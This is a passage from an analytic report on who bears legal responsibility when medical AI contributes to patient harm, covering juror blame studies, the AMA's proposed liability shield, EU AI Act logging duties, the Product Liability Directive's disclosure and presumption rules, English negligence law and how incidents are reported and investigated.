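Reading a few paragraphs on a screen is a poor substitute for sitting through a trial. Real jurors look at the scan and spend days listening to experts who contradict each other. Tacconelli and colleagues told participants that the treatment had caused the harm, but in a real case that may be the main dispute. Bernstein's participants judged only one defendant. A family can also sue the hospital or the software company, and a jury that could divide the blame might be more lenient toward the radiologist.

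The percentages also describe individuals, while a jury decides as a group. Suppose a court drew juries of twelve at random from each of Bernstein's brain bleed groups and had them vote before any discussion. A majority would favour the patient in 56% of juries from the group without AI and 92% of juries from the group that read about the flag. A 17-point difference between individuals becomes a 36-point difference between juries' first votes. Discussion could widen or close that gap, and many courts require more than a simple majority.

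The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. A correct AI flag counted against the radiologist in both of Bernstein's stories, and rejecting standard advice lowered ratings from both doctors and lay people. Insurers and hospitals can respond to such findings before any verdict. Brian Sheppard, who co-wrote the *Nature Health* study, told Penn State that the findings could inform decisions about whether to settle a case or which workflow to require.

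### Whom patients blame

Patients seem more likely to complain about an injury when AI was involved in their care. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes two studies by Jungmin Choi, Yeun Joon Kim and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Public Health* in 2026. The first compared how people reacted to a hospital when they attributed an injury from medical care to AI, to a doctor or to both. Participants held the hospital more responsible, and were more likely to take legal action, when AI was involved than when only a doctor was.

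The second study varied how the doctor and the AI worked together. In the "autonomous" version, the AI does the main task under light supervision. In the "sequential" version, the AI produces an output that the doctor reviews or builds on. In the "interactive" version, the doctor makes an independent assessment and incorporates the AI's input. Participants blamed the hospital significantly less in the interactive version and were less likely to complain.

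The results fit the double-reading experiment, since people are more forgiving when a doctor has visibly thought about the case. But these findings cover only blame of the hospital, not who gets the rest of the blame. A closely involved doctor may make the hospital look better by taking on the responsibility, which would protect the hospital but leave the doctor with more of the blame. In line with this, a 2025 article by Johns Hopkins researchers, quoted by Bettelheim, found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than the software's vendor, the health system that adopted it or the regulator, because people believe the human operator is in control.

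People may assign responsibility differently when asked before anything has gone wrong. For *Cautious optimism*, Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025) interviewed or surveyed 20 people in the UK, 17 of whom placed themselves in a minority or marginalised group. The participants saw responsibility for dealing with the harms of medical AI as shared, but placed it mainly with regulators. However, jurors in a malpractice trial usually hear from the doctor and never from a regulator. The sample was also small, and the researchers chose it for variety.

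### Trust and well-founded trust

Patients' trust is well founded if they trust accurate tools more than inaccurate ones. Most research measures only how much people trust a tool or whom they blame, and a hospital could gain trust and avoid blame without making anyone safer.

The Cambridge article suggests that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaboration with doctors. That description would be honest where doctors form their own view first, but it would create unwarranted trust in a hospital where one doctor approves 150 AI results an hour. The event log could establish whether the description is accurate, because it records when each result arrived and how soon the doctor signed it off. The Jabbour trial showed that even an attentive doctor is only a partial safeguard.

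Telling patients that AI is involved can also worsen the information they give. In a second study in the Cambridge article, which Kim wrote with colleagues in Germany, people describing symptoms for a fictional medical assessment gave worse descriptions if they believed they were writing to an AI than if they believed they were writing to a doctor. The effect was moderate, but it could make an accurate tool less accurate in use, and tests that supply the symptoms would not detect it. An investigator who finds a vague account of chest pain in a chatbot log should therefore ask whether the patient would have told a nurse more. Concealing the AI would avoid the problem, but it would deceive the patient.

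Townsend's interviewees raised explainability and transparency among their concerns, but explanations can reassure people even when the output is wrong. Trust may not become better founded with time either. One patient in the NHS chest X-ray evaluation predicted that "the longer it's in, the more confident we'll become", and the group expected patients to tolerate errors less as a result. Long use justifies confidence only if somebody has been counting the errors. A patient could learn more from how many bleeds the tool missed at this hospital last year and how often doctors who overruled it were right, because both figures rise when the tool gets worse.

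### The doctor as "liability sink"

Doctors' organisations argue that the law already places blame on the nearest human, as jurors tend to do. The Medical Protection Society, which represents British doctors accused of wrongdoing, warned in June 2026 that clinicians could become the "liability sink" for AI mistakes, according to The Guardian (2026). In one of its examples, a tool misses a lung tumour on an X-ray and the patient goes untreated until the cancer has spread. In another, software wrongly recommends a higher dose of the blood thinner warfarin and the patient bleeds severely. The society says the clinician in such cases might be "held wholly liable" under current UK rules.

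The society's argument is stronger for the missed tumour than for the warfarin dose. A doctor can check the dose against a blood test and a guideline in a minute, but checking for a missed tumour means reading the X-ray again, which removes much of the point of using the software.

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), a *BMJ* article, objects that this safeguard assumes doctors who are already short of time and attention can also catch the errors of systems whose workings they can't see. The article also argues that relying on clinician review shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

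In one example, an endocrinologist looks at a lump in the thyroid on ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. Accepting the output may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. A doctor who overrides it has to document and justify the decision and reassure the patient, and may be liable for a delayed cancer diagnosis if the tool was right. Accepting the output is easier and legally safer, even when the doctor's own judgement is better.

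This is a good argument against treating a clinician's review as a guarantee, but a weaker one against having the review at all, because a check that catches some errors is still useful alongside others. Hospitals can measure how many errors it catches. If a log shows that doctors reversed only 5 of 100 wrong outputs, the hospital can no longer call them the safeguard, and it would be unfair to blame a doctor for not reversing one of the other 95.

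### What the American Medical Association wants

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, published a framework on 29 October 2026 that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. It also targets indemnification clauses, contract terms that can pass a vendor's legal costs to its customer (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The AMA argues that doctors shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when much of the tool's development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The division follows the principle that accountability should rest with whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*).

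In the head CT case, this principle could point to the manufacturer, the hospital or the doctor. The manufacturer was best placed to prevent the harm if it knew that its tool often missed thin bleeds and didn't disclose this. The hospital was best placed if it bought a tool calibrated on outpatients and used it in the emergency department. The doctor was best placed if she saw a dark swelling behind the patient's ear and ignored it. Deciding among them requires the manufacturer's test results, the hospital's validation records and the patient's chart.

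Two weeks later the AMA called for federal and state laws to shield physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though they used it as intended. The policy, described in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), would also require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. Hospitals, insurers and technology vendors would be responsible for harm caused by errors in the tools they require doctors to use.

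The AMA reasonably argues that doctors may lack the information they need to catch an AI's mistake. In its example, a system makes a plausible treatment recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, which the doctor may be unable to verify. AI triage can also misjudge how urgent a case is without the treating doctor ever knowing, and it is hard to call a doctor careless about an output nobody showed her.

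Contracts that doctors may never have read can also expose them to liability. Bettelheim reports that in an Alabama case over a death that followed the use of heart-screening software, the developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

Hospitals generally favour making developers and vendors monitor how AI systems perform, because hospitals struggle to find flaws in opaque software. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring duties that ignore a product's actual risk. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that health systems and the leading AI laboratories are in a "standoff" over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. Anderson says care providers are liable in most states today, but he sees a sign of change in Doctronic, a company that is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in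 Utah and has bought malpractice insurance.

In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of radiologists expected the radiologist to carry legal responsibility for harm from an AI system, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

### The case against a shield

One objection is that a doctor who can't be sued may check less carefully. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* raises this risk whenever several parties share responsibility, because each may feel less accountable. The physicians Parsons and Rodman argue in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that clinicians must remain accountable for treatment decisions even if AI becomes better at diagnosis. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they regard accepting risk and taking responsibility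 for the outcome as duties that software can't take over. Their argument leaves room for some protection from lawsuits, since a doctor could still answer to a licensing board or an employer. But it conflicts with the idea that doctors fulfill their responsibility simply by using a tool as intended.

A more practical difficulty is that the shield may leave out the doctors jurors blame most. It would protect a doctor when the product causes the injury, for example when she follows bad advice. But Bernstein's jurors were harshest on a radiologist who rejected good advice, when the product had worked. Because a doctor could still be held liable for overruling good advice, her safest course legally would be to follow the software every time, and patients would lose whatever protection her independent judgement provides. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by giving the same protection to a doctor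 who overrules the software for sound reasons that she writes down at the time.

Injured patients might also have nobody to sue, and so recover nothing, if a state shielded the doctor while courts continued to accept licences like the one in Alabama. The AMA's demand that vendors be insured would solve this only if vendors were liable too, so passing the shield without the rest of the package would leave patients worse off than they are now.

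The shield would also increase the need for records. Whether a doctor used a tool "as intended" depends on the tool's version, its instructions, the patient and what appeared on the screen. If nobody logged these facts, neither the doctor nor the family could prove whether the shield applied.

### What doctors write down

Doctors change their behaviour to avoid lawsuits even when they misjudge the risk of being sued. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) reviews research showing that doctors order extra tests or pass difficult patients to specialists, and that changes in the law often don't change how much risk they perceive. Shielding doctors from liability might therefore reduce unnecessary scans less than supporters hope.

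Mansi and Riedl also interviewed ten physicians, from second-year residents to experienced clinicians. They showed the physicians a mock-up of a patient record with an AI that recommends drug doses, then asked what mistakes the computer and the doctors might make. They avoided mentioning the law so they wouldn't steer the answers. The physicians worried about data that leaves out what a doctor learns at the bedside, and about errors that staff had typed into the record and that would carry over into the AI's recommendations. They also feared that in a busy hospital they or their colleagues would default to the AI's decision.

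The doctors all had ways of limiting their legal risk, especially their own clinical judgement, but they didn't know how an AI system would change these. They were unsure, for example, about documentation. Mansi and Riedl conclude that such systems should tell doctors how notes and audit requests might be used in a lawsuit. That would be fair to doctors, but it might also encourage them to write notes mainly for a future judge, such as "AI result reviewed and considered", which protects the doctor a little but gives an investigator almost no useful information.

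Legal risk probably also affects which decisions doctors explain in their notes. The endocrinologist who overrides the thyroid tool has to justify it in writing, while a colleague who accepts the same output does not. Charts would then include reasons for most disagreements with AI but few agreements. The doctor in the head CT example agreed with "no bleed, 0.98", so her note may not mention the tool. Two years later, she may be unable to show whether she examined the woman and reached the same conclusion herself or relied only on the tool.

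## What the law requires to be recorded, disclosed and presumed

The doctor in the head CT case may have no note of how she used the tool, so she and the family depend on records that other people kept. The law partly determines whether those records exist. The EU's AI Act will require medical AI to produce logs, but not before August 2028. Under a new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, courts can order manufacturers to disclose evidence and can presume some facts that a patient can't prove. English negligence law gives patients less help, though judges can hold a missing record against a party that should have kept it.

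### Logs under the AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess the device before sale, as it does for most diagnostic software. Machinery makers won an exemption in 2026, but medical device makers, who had also hoped for one, must comply with both the AI Act and device law, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026).

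The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product after sale and watch how it operates in use. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. The manufacturer of a bleed detector could therefore log the time, version and score, leave out the processed image, and argue that this was enough to monitor the product. An investigator could not then check whether the software had removed a layer of blood along with the skull.

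*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors do not satisfy the Act, because many serious failures come from how people delegate to a system and oversee it. This reading of the law seems ambitious, since Article 12 requires traceability of the system's functioning, but investigators do lack records of delegation and oversight. For example, a log that shows "no bleed, 0.98" at 02:14 does not show whether the doctor relied on that result.

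The manufacturer and the hospital must each keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The period must also suit the system's purpose, according to RGPD's copy of *Article 26*. A lawyer could argue that six months is too short for a tool that looks for slow-growing tumours, but a hospital that deletes its logs after seven months has met the stated minimum. If the tool runs on the manufacturer's servers, the hospital may control no logs at all. The manufacturer must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the product goes on the market. A family that discovers an error after a year may therefore learn how the designers meant the tool to work, but not what it did when it was used on the patient.

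### When the duties start

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products listed in Annex I, which include medical devices. For medical devices, this is a year later than planned.

Many devices will remain outside the rules even then. If a manufacturer sells the first copy of a bleed detector in July 2028, it can still sell new copies without the logging function in 2035, provided it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. That may include detectors made for public hospitals, depending on whether those hospitals count as public authorities.

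The European Union also told the European Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, which of the Act's requirements can be limited because device law already gives equal protection. The requirements it may limit include the manufacturer's duties to build in logging and keep the logs. It may not limit the hospital's duty to keep logs, but that duty has little effect if the device produces none. The Commission must not reduce the overall level of protection, so a fair test of its decision will be whether device law alone would have preserved a record of the woman's scan.

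### A right to an explanation that misses most devices

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation when a hospital or other user bases a decision about them on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or rights. The right applies only to systems listed in Annex III, so it does not cover most diagnostic devices, which are high-risk through Annex I. The duty to tell people that AI assisted a decision about them has the same limit, so the woman might never learn that software was used to analyse her scan.

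Annex III does include systems for triaging emergency patients, and a lawyer might argue that this covers a detector that decides which scans a radiologist reads first. The hospital would then have to explain the role of the AI and the main elements of the decision. It could answer that the software reported no bleed and the doctor considered this alongside her examination, but that would not explain why the score was 0.98. The Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, though not Article 86, so it is doubtful that anyone can use the right before December 2027.

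AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, points out that Article 86 applies only where other EU law gives no such right. The main alternative is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. That right covers decisions made solely by automated means, but a doctor decided to discharge the woman. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A patient whose doctor approves every output could try the same argument, and the event log would be the best evidence for it.

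### When a court can order disclosure

The Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It expressly covers software, including AI, as the law firm Covington (2025) explains. The patient must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

Suppose the woman lives in an EU country that has adopted the new rules, and her hospital bought the detector in 2027. Under the old rules her claim might have failed at the start, because she couldn't say what was wrong with the software without documents that only the manufacturer had. Article 9 of the directive addresses this problem, but once she has brought a claim, she must present enough facts and evidence to make it plausible. She could use the chart entry "no bleed, 0.98", the second scan, and a report from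 a radiologist who reread the first scan blind and found blood.

The court must then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as is necessary and proportionate. That could include the version and threshold in use, test results for thin bleeds and earlier complaints. A judge can also require the manufacturer to make the material understandable. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), this may mean compiling or classifying evidence instead of handing over documents as they are. The firm also warns that communications with in-house lawyers are not privileged in many member states, so the manufacturer could have to disclose an internal legal memo about missed bleeds.

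Article 9 applies to evidence that the defendant has. The hospital is usually the detector's user, not its manufacturer, so an order against the manufacturer would not cover the hospital's event log. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would also have allowed disclosure orders against users of high-risk AI, but withdrew it. The family would have to use national procedural law to obtain the hospital's records.

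### When a court can presume a defect or its effect

Article 10 sets out the presumptions. The last column applies them to the invented case.

| What the court finds | What it presumes | Head CT case |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | Defect | The manufacturer withholds its test results for thin bleeds |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | The tool lacks a safety function that the law requires |
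| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | Defect | Unlikely to help, since sound detectors miss some bleeds |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation | The tool often misses thin bleeds, and hers went untreated |
| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | Nobody can explain the 0.98, but other evidence points to a fault |

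The last row matters most for an opaque model. The directive's introductory recitals list machine learning as a source of technical complexity, and under them the claimant need not explain an AI system's specific characteristics or how these make causation harder to prove. Opacity therefore no longer defeats the claim automatically, but she still has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. A single miss would not be enough. A defect would be much easier to infer if the manufacturer promised in its instructions that the tool catches 90% of thin bleeds and the disclosed records showed that it caught 60%.

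The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It might prove that the result reached the screen after the doctor had discharged the woman, though that proof would depend on the hospital's time stamps. It might also use the development risk defence, which protects a manufacturer if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A company whose network had learned an unsuspected shortcut would want to use this defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will not allow it and that Germany keeps it for most products.

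The recitals also connect the directive to the AI Act. They give the example of a product that is presumed defective because it lacks a legally required means of logging its operation. The AI Act will not require a bleed detector to have one until August 2028. Even then, the presumption would establish only the defect. The woman would have to establish causation in another way, because a missed bleed is not the typical result of a missing log.

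A patient generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the manufacturer's identity, and claims for slow-developing injuries can survive for up to 25 years after the product went on the market. A company that deletes its logs after six months may therefore have nothing left to disclose when the patient sues. If the deletion was lawful, it is hard to call it a refusal to disclose, so the patient would have to rely on the "excessive difficulties" rule.

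### How ready the member states are

The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive unless someone substantially modifies them. A software update can count as a substantial modification, so a detector that a hospital installed in 2025 might move to the new rules after an update, and its version number would show which rules applied.

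Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law. Twelve states had draft legislation, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven had taken initial steps, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. National legislation matters to patients because a directive alone does not give a private person rights against a private company. In a state that misses the deadline, judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but the woman could not invoke Article 10 directly against the manufacturer.

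National laws may also differ. Finland and Sweden proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption easier to obtain, although the directive does not expressly let states vary this threshold. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) notes that court rulings settling such points will take time, because only newly marketed products can give rise to them. According to CMS's *Transposition Time*, Northern Ireland must also implement the directive. Patients in Belfast and London may therefore soon have different rights over the same software.

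### Negligence and what a doctor could have known

A patient in England can also sue for negligence, and must then prove that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did. *Bolitho* (1997) made clear that this opinion must have a logical basis.

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, asks how these tests apply when software is more accurate than the average doctor. She answers by distinguishing two kinds of information. Pre-deployment transparency means that doctors can learn a tool's intended scope, the origin of its data and its limits before anyone adopts it. Post-deployment interpretability means that they can understand each output in clinical terms well enough to judge whether it fits the patient.

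Berz argues that a doctor's duty to use a tool arises only if regulators have approved it, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and adequate information is available. A doctor who then declines to use it must give a more specific reason than general unease, such as the patient being outside the group it was designed for. A duty to follow a particular output arises only if the doctor can also interpret it.

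The doctor who accepted "no bleed, 0.98" would start in a good legal position if NICE had endorsed the tool. She could lose that advantage by using the tool outside its scope or ignoring signs that contradicted its result. Berz adds that when the consequences could be grave, an output with no discernible rationale may create a duty to investigate further. That duty could arise with almost every negative head CT result, since the result comes without reasons and a missed bleed can kill. If doctors had to recheck every such scan, the tool would save them little work.

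This account is weakest in relying on heat maps, LIME and SHAP to make outputs interpretable. Berz suggests that a doctor may be liable for failing to check a prediction when the heat map contradicts it, but the Jabbour trial suggests that a court should not treat a heat map as a clear warning. Berz also makes a more promising suggestion, that the screen show whether the patient differs from those in the training data. An investigator could later check that warning against the records.

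Causation may be harder to prove than carelessness. Berz discusses a case about oral contraceptives, *XYZ v Schering* (2002), in which the court considered whether a doubling of risk could establish causation. The arithmetic is simple. If the rate of missed bleeds is *r*<sub>0</sub> without a tool and *r*<sub>1</sub> with it, and the tool never prevents a miss, then the share of misses that it caused is

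$$\frac{r_1-r_0}{r_1}$$

This exceeds one half when *r*<sub>1</sub> is more than twice *r*<sub>0</sub>. If misses rose from 20 to 50 per 1,000 bleeds after a faulty update, 60% of the later misses would be due to the update, and a given patient's miss would more likely than not be one of them. Berz notes that such reasoning needs sound and complete data, and that judges are reluctant to let statistics replace proof about the individual. A hospital with a complete event log could at least supply the data.

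### Inferences from a record that nobody made

Judges can respond to missing evidence without reversing the burden of proof. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), an employer had not carried out mandatory noise assessments. No measurements existed, so the court viewed the worker's evidence more favourably and the employer's arguments sceptically. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), a call log was missing. The defendant had no duty to preserve it, and the judge declined to draw the inference the claimant wanted.

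A record that never existed can therefore count against a defendant, but usually only if the defendant should have made it. Berz argues that the principle does not depend entirely on statutory logging duties and that whoever is best placed to preserve evidence about an AI system must do so. She relies partly on *Shawe-Lincoln*, which is awkward support because the claimant lost on this point. An English hospital is not subject to the EU's AI Act, so if it never logged the detector's output, the family would have to find a duty to log it elsewhere, perhaps in professional rules on medical records or in the hospital's own policies.

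An inference also helps with some questions much more than others. If the parties dispute whether the result appeared before the discharge, and the hospital should have recorded the time, a judge can prefer the family's account. But the judge can't infer from a missing log why *z* came out at 3.9, and nobody breached a duty by failing to save an explanation that never existed. It is unclear what happens if the vendor lost the log and the family sued only the hospital. Berz calls for hospitals to record both the AI's advice and how staff weighed it, which would mean fewer cases depend on inferences.

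### Safety files in the NHS

Two English standards already require safety records for health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy their products. Both require a hazard log, which lists the ways the software could harm patients, the measures to prevent that harm and the supporting evidence. They also require a clinical safety case, which is a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and continued monitoring after the software goes live. A hazard log might contain the entry "tool may miss thin bleeds", but unlike an event log, it would not show what the tool reported for the woman.

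*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) argues that the NHS clinical safety standards assume predictable software and give no method for documenting an AI model's reasoning. It proposes adding explanations to the existing files at five stages, from the first search for hazards to monitoring after release. In a simulated example, SHAP shows that a sepsis model relies too heavily on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate. The safety team records a new hazard, that the model might miss unusual cases, and the developers retrain it. Later checks track changes in which features matter most.

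After an injury, such an entry could be strong evidence that the manufacturer or hospital had known about a weakness. It might also help with the problem in *Shawe-Lincoln*. If a hospital's safety file named event logging as a safeguard and the hospital never switched logging on, the family could point to a commitment the hospital had broken.

The proposal has not been tested in a hospital, and its example was designed to show it working. Real importance scores may misrepresent how the model reached its output, and the hazard log would then contain false alarms and miss real dangers. Gigiu partly acknowledges this risk by treating explanations as supporting evidence, alongside tests of accuracy and bias. Comparing logged predictions with outcomes, as the Bern team did, would also help.

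### Reviewable reasons in the United States

In American law, whether the FDA regulates decision-support software depends partly on whether a doctor can check the reasons for its recommendations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, such software is not a medical device if it does not analyse medical images or signals, works with medical information, supports a health professional's decisions, and lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations so that she does not rely primarily on them. The FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, recommends a plain-language account of the algorithm's logic, its data and its test results. The revision also relaxed the agency's approach to software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

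The head CT detector analyses an image, so it counts as a device even if it explains its results well. The condition offers some software an exemption from FDA regulation, but it gives patients no right to an explanation. It also suits language models poorly, because the fluent reasons they generate for review may not reflect how they produced their output.

Since January 2025, a separate federal rule has required developers who supply predictive tools with certified health-record software to give users 31 "source attributes" for each tool, such as its intended use, training data and validation results. In December 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed to remove this requirement, so an investigator has to check which version of the rule applied at the time of the injury. Like a model card, even a full set of attributes describes the product in general, not what it did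 for one patient.

### Trade secrets and cost

Manufacturers object that disclosure could give their competitors valuable information. The Product Liability Directive requires courts to take trade secrets into account and lets them protect confidentiality, for example by restricting who may see a document. In a 2025 case about credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company claiming secrecy must hand the disputed information to the court or regulator, which then weighs the interests on both sides. Much of what a family needs is not very secret. A competitor would learn almost nothing from the time, version and output of one run, and an expert could submit edited copies of the scan to the tool without seeing its weights. The objection is stronger for training data and internal test results, which are both commercially sensitive and useful for finding a defect.

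Cost is a more practical objection. The European Union justified its delay partly by saying that costs could be much higher if the duties applied before technical standards were ready. Hospitals already face many rules, and Berz counts 29 compliance steps for adopting AI in the NHS, 20 of them legally necessary. But a basic record is cheap. At two kilobytes per scan, the version, score, threshold and times for 50,000 head CTs would take up 100 megabytes, less than many single CT studies. Storing processed images and keeping old software working costs far more, so a legislator worried about expense could require the basic record for every scan and the rest only after a complaint or a known injury.

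Without such records, injured patients must pay experts to reconstruct what a short log entry would have shown. Berz suggests that no-fault compensation might suit areas where nobody can reliably work out who caused the harm. The woman could then receive compensation sooner, but the hospital would still need the records to find out whether the detector was missing other patients' bleeds.

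## How harm involving medical AI is investigated

A hospital can look for other patients whose bleeds its detector missed only after someone notices one missed bleed and suspects the software. In the United States, reports of such events go into MAUDE, the FDA's public database of medical device adverse events. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and malfunctions that could kill or seriously injure someone if they happened again.

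### What reaches the FDA

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to AI devices. Two kinds of product, a system that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of these. By the paper's own counts, the four product types with the most reports produced 82% of the total, although the paper states that fewer than five devices produced over 98%. The FDA category for software that sorts scans by urgency, which includes many bleed detectors, had two reports. A detector that catches 90% of bleeds hasn't malfunctioned when it misses one, so a hospital may think there is nothing to report.

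Many of the reports contain too little information to investigate. None of the 943 gave the location of the event. The date was missing from 32%, compared with 21.9% for medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 12.7%. A missing date matters especially for software, because without it nobody can work out which version was running. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received version updates.

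The labels on the reports can mislead too. Two of the 943 are labelled "death", but neither report gave a reason to blame the glucose monitor. Another, labelled "injury", concerns a patient whose heart test came back negative and who later had serious chest pain. Babic and colleagues report that the manufacturer, HeartFlow, traced the false negative to an analyst's mistake and found no fault in its own software. The database doesn't show whether anyone outside the company checked these findings.

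Other counts differ because researchers have no simple way to find the relevant reports. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* found that device databases have no codes specific to AI, so its team had to adapt its searches to each database and screen reports by hand. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 489 events for 36 devices, including 30 injuries and one death. In a separate set of 266 reports that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite, 16% described actual harm and 4% near misses. None of these figures is a rate of harm, because nobody recorded how often doctors used the devices. The reports also rarely show whether a problem came from the AI, the hardware, the data transfer or the user.

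Reviewing cases finds problems that nobody reported. According to Sebin and Karaman Sebin, reviewers judged that a language model used in 16 Kenyan clinics had made actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 consultations. Of those recommendations, 67 reached the final documentation. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure and no serious adverse event that the researchers linked to the tool. Investigators who find a harmful recommendation in the notes therefore have reason to check whether the patient was injured, but they can't assume so.

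### Safety investigators and coroners in England

England's national Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates risks to patients so that it can learn from them. In August 2026 it began an investigation of AI scribes in hospitals, according to HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026). HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* says the investigators will examine how scribes have contributed or may contribute to harm, and who is accountable for their safety. HSSIB also found signs that the systems for reporting AI incidents are not yet developed enough to reveal new risks reliably. It expects to publish its findings in summer 2027.

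The government plans to transfer HSSIB's functions to the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals. James Titcombe, the chief executive of Patient Safety Watch, objects that regulation and safety investigation serve different purposes. Staff may well tell investigators less if the same body also rates their hospital.

Coroners investigate deaths at inquests, which establish how someone died but don't decide who is liable. *AI in healthcare and implications for inquests* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Hill Dickinson, asks who could "speak" for an AI system as a witness. The doctor can describe how she used the result but not how the model produced it, and the manufacturer's engineer never met the patient. The firm expects coroners to need outside experts and advises hospitals to preserve audit trails, version histories, risk assessments and usage logs. A coroner who finds a continuing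 danger can issue a Prevention of Future Deaths report, so an inquest into one death could lead to changes at every hospital that uses the tool.

### Four tasks after an AI failure

In a 2026 analysis, the safety researcher Carl Macrae wrote that when AI harms a patient, a health service must be able to detect that AI was involved, bring together evidence that different parties hold, explain what happened, and decide who must make which improvements.

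Harm involving medical AI is hard to detect because staff under-report problems with technology, and a patient's chart may not mention that software was used. Macrae therefore wants hospitals to monitor tools continuously instead of waiting for someone to file a report. For example, if doctors used to overrule a detector in 6% of cases and now do so in 1%, they may have stopped checking its results. Monitoring lets the hospital find this out before anyone is hurt.

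The evidence is scattered among several parties. In the head CT case, the hospital has the chart and the access logs, the manufacturer has the version history and test results, and the family knows what the doctor told them. Some of them may fear blame or the loss of commercial secrets, so Macrae calls for formal agreements on sharing. The best time to make one is probably at purchase, when the hospital can still refuse to buy unless the manufacturer promises to keep old versions working.

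*After harm involving AI* (Johnston, Adams and Kalra, 2026) adopts Macrae's view that an explanation has to cover both the technology and the system around it. An engineer might prove that an AI detector missed a bleed without learning that the hospital had no radiologist on site at night. Improvements then have to apply to everyone who contributed to the risk, including the managers who bought the tool and the regulators who approved it. If the hospital only retrains the doctor, the tool will give the next doctor the same wrong result.

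### The London Protocol and its adaptation

Hospitals already use methods such as the London Protocol, first published in 2004, to investigate incidents that involve no AI. Vincent, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *Systems Analysis of Clinical Incidents*, set out the current edition, and Vincent, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Systems analysis of clinical incidents*, describe how they developed it. Their central idea is that an incident provides "a window on the system", so investigators study one patient's care to learn how the hospital works.

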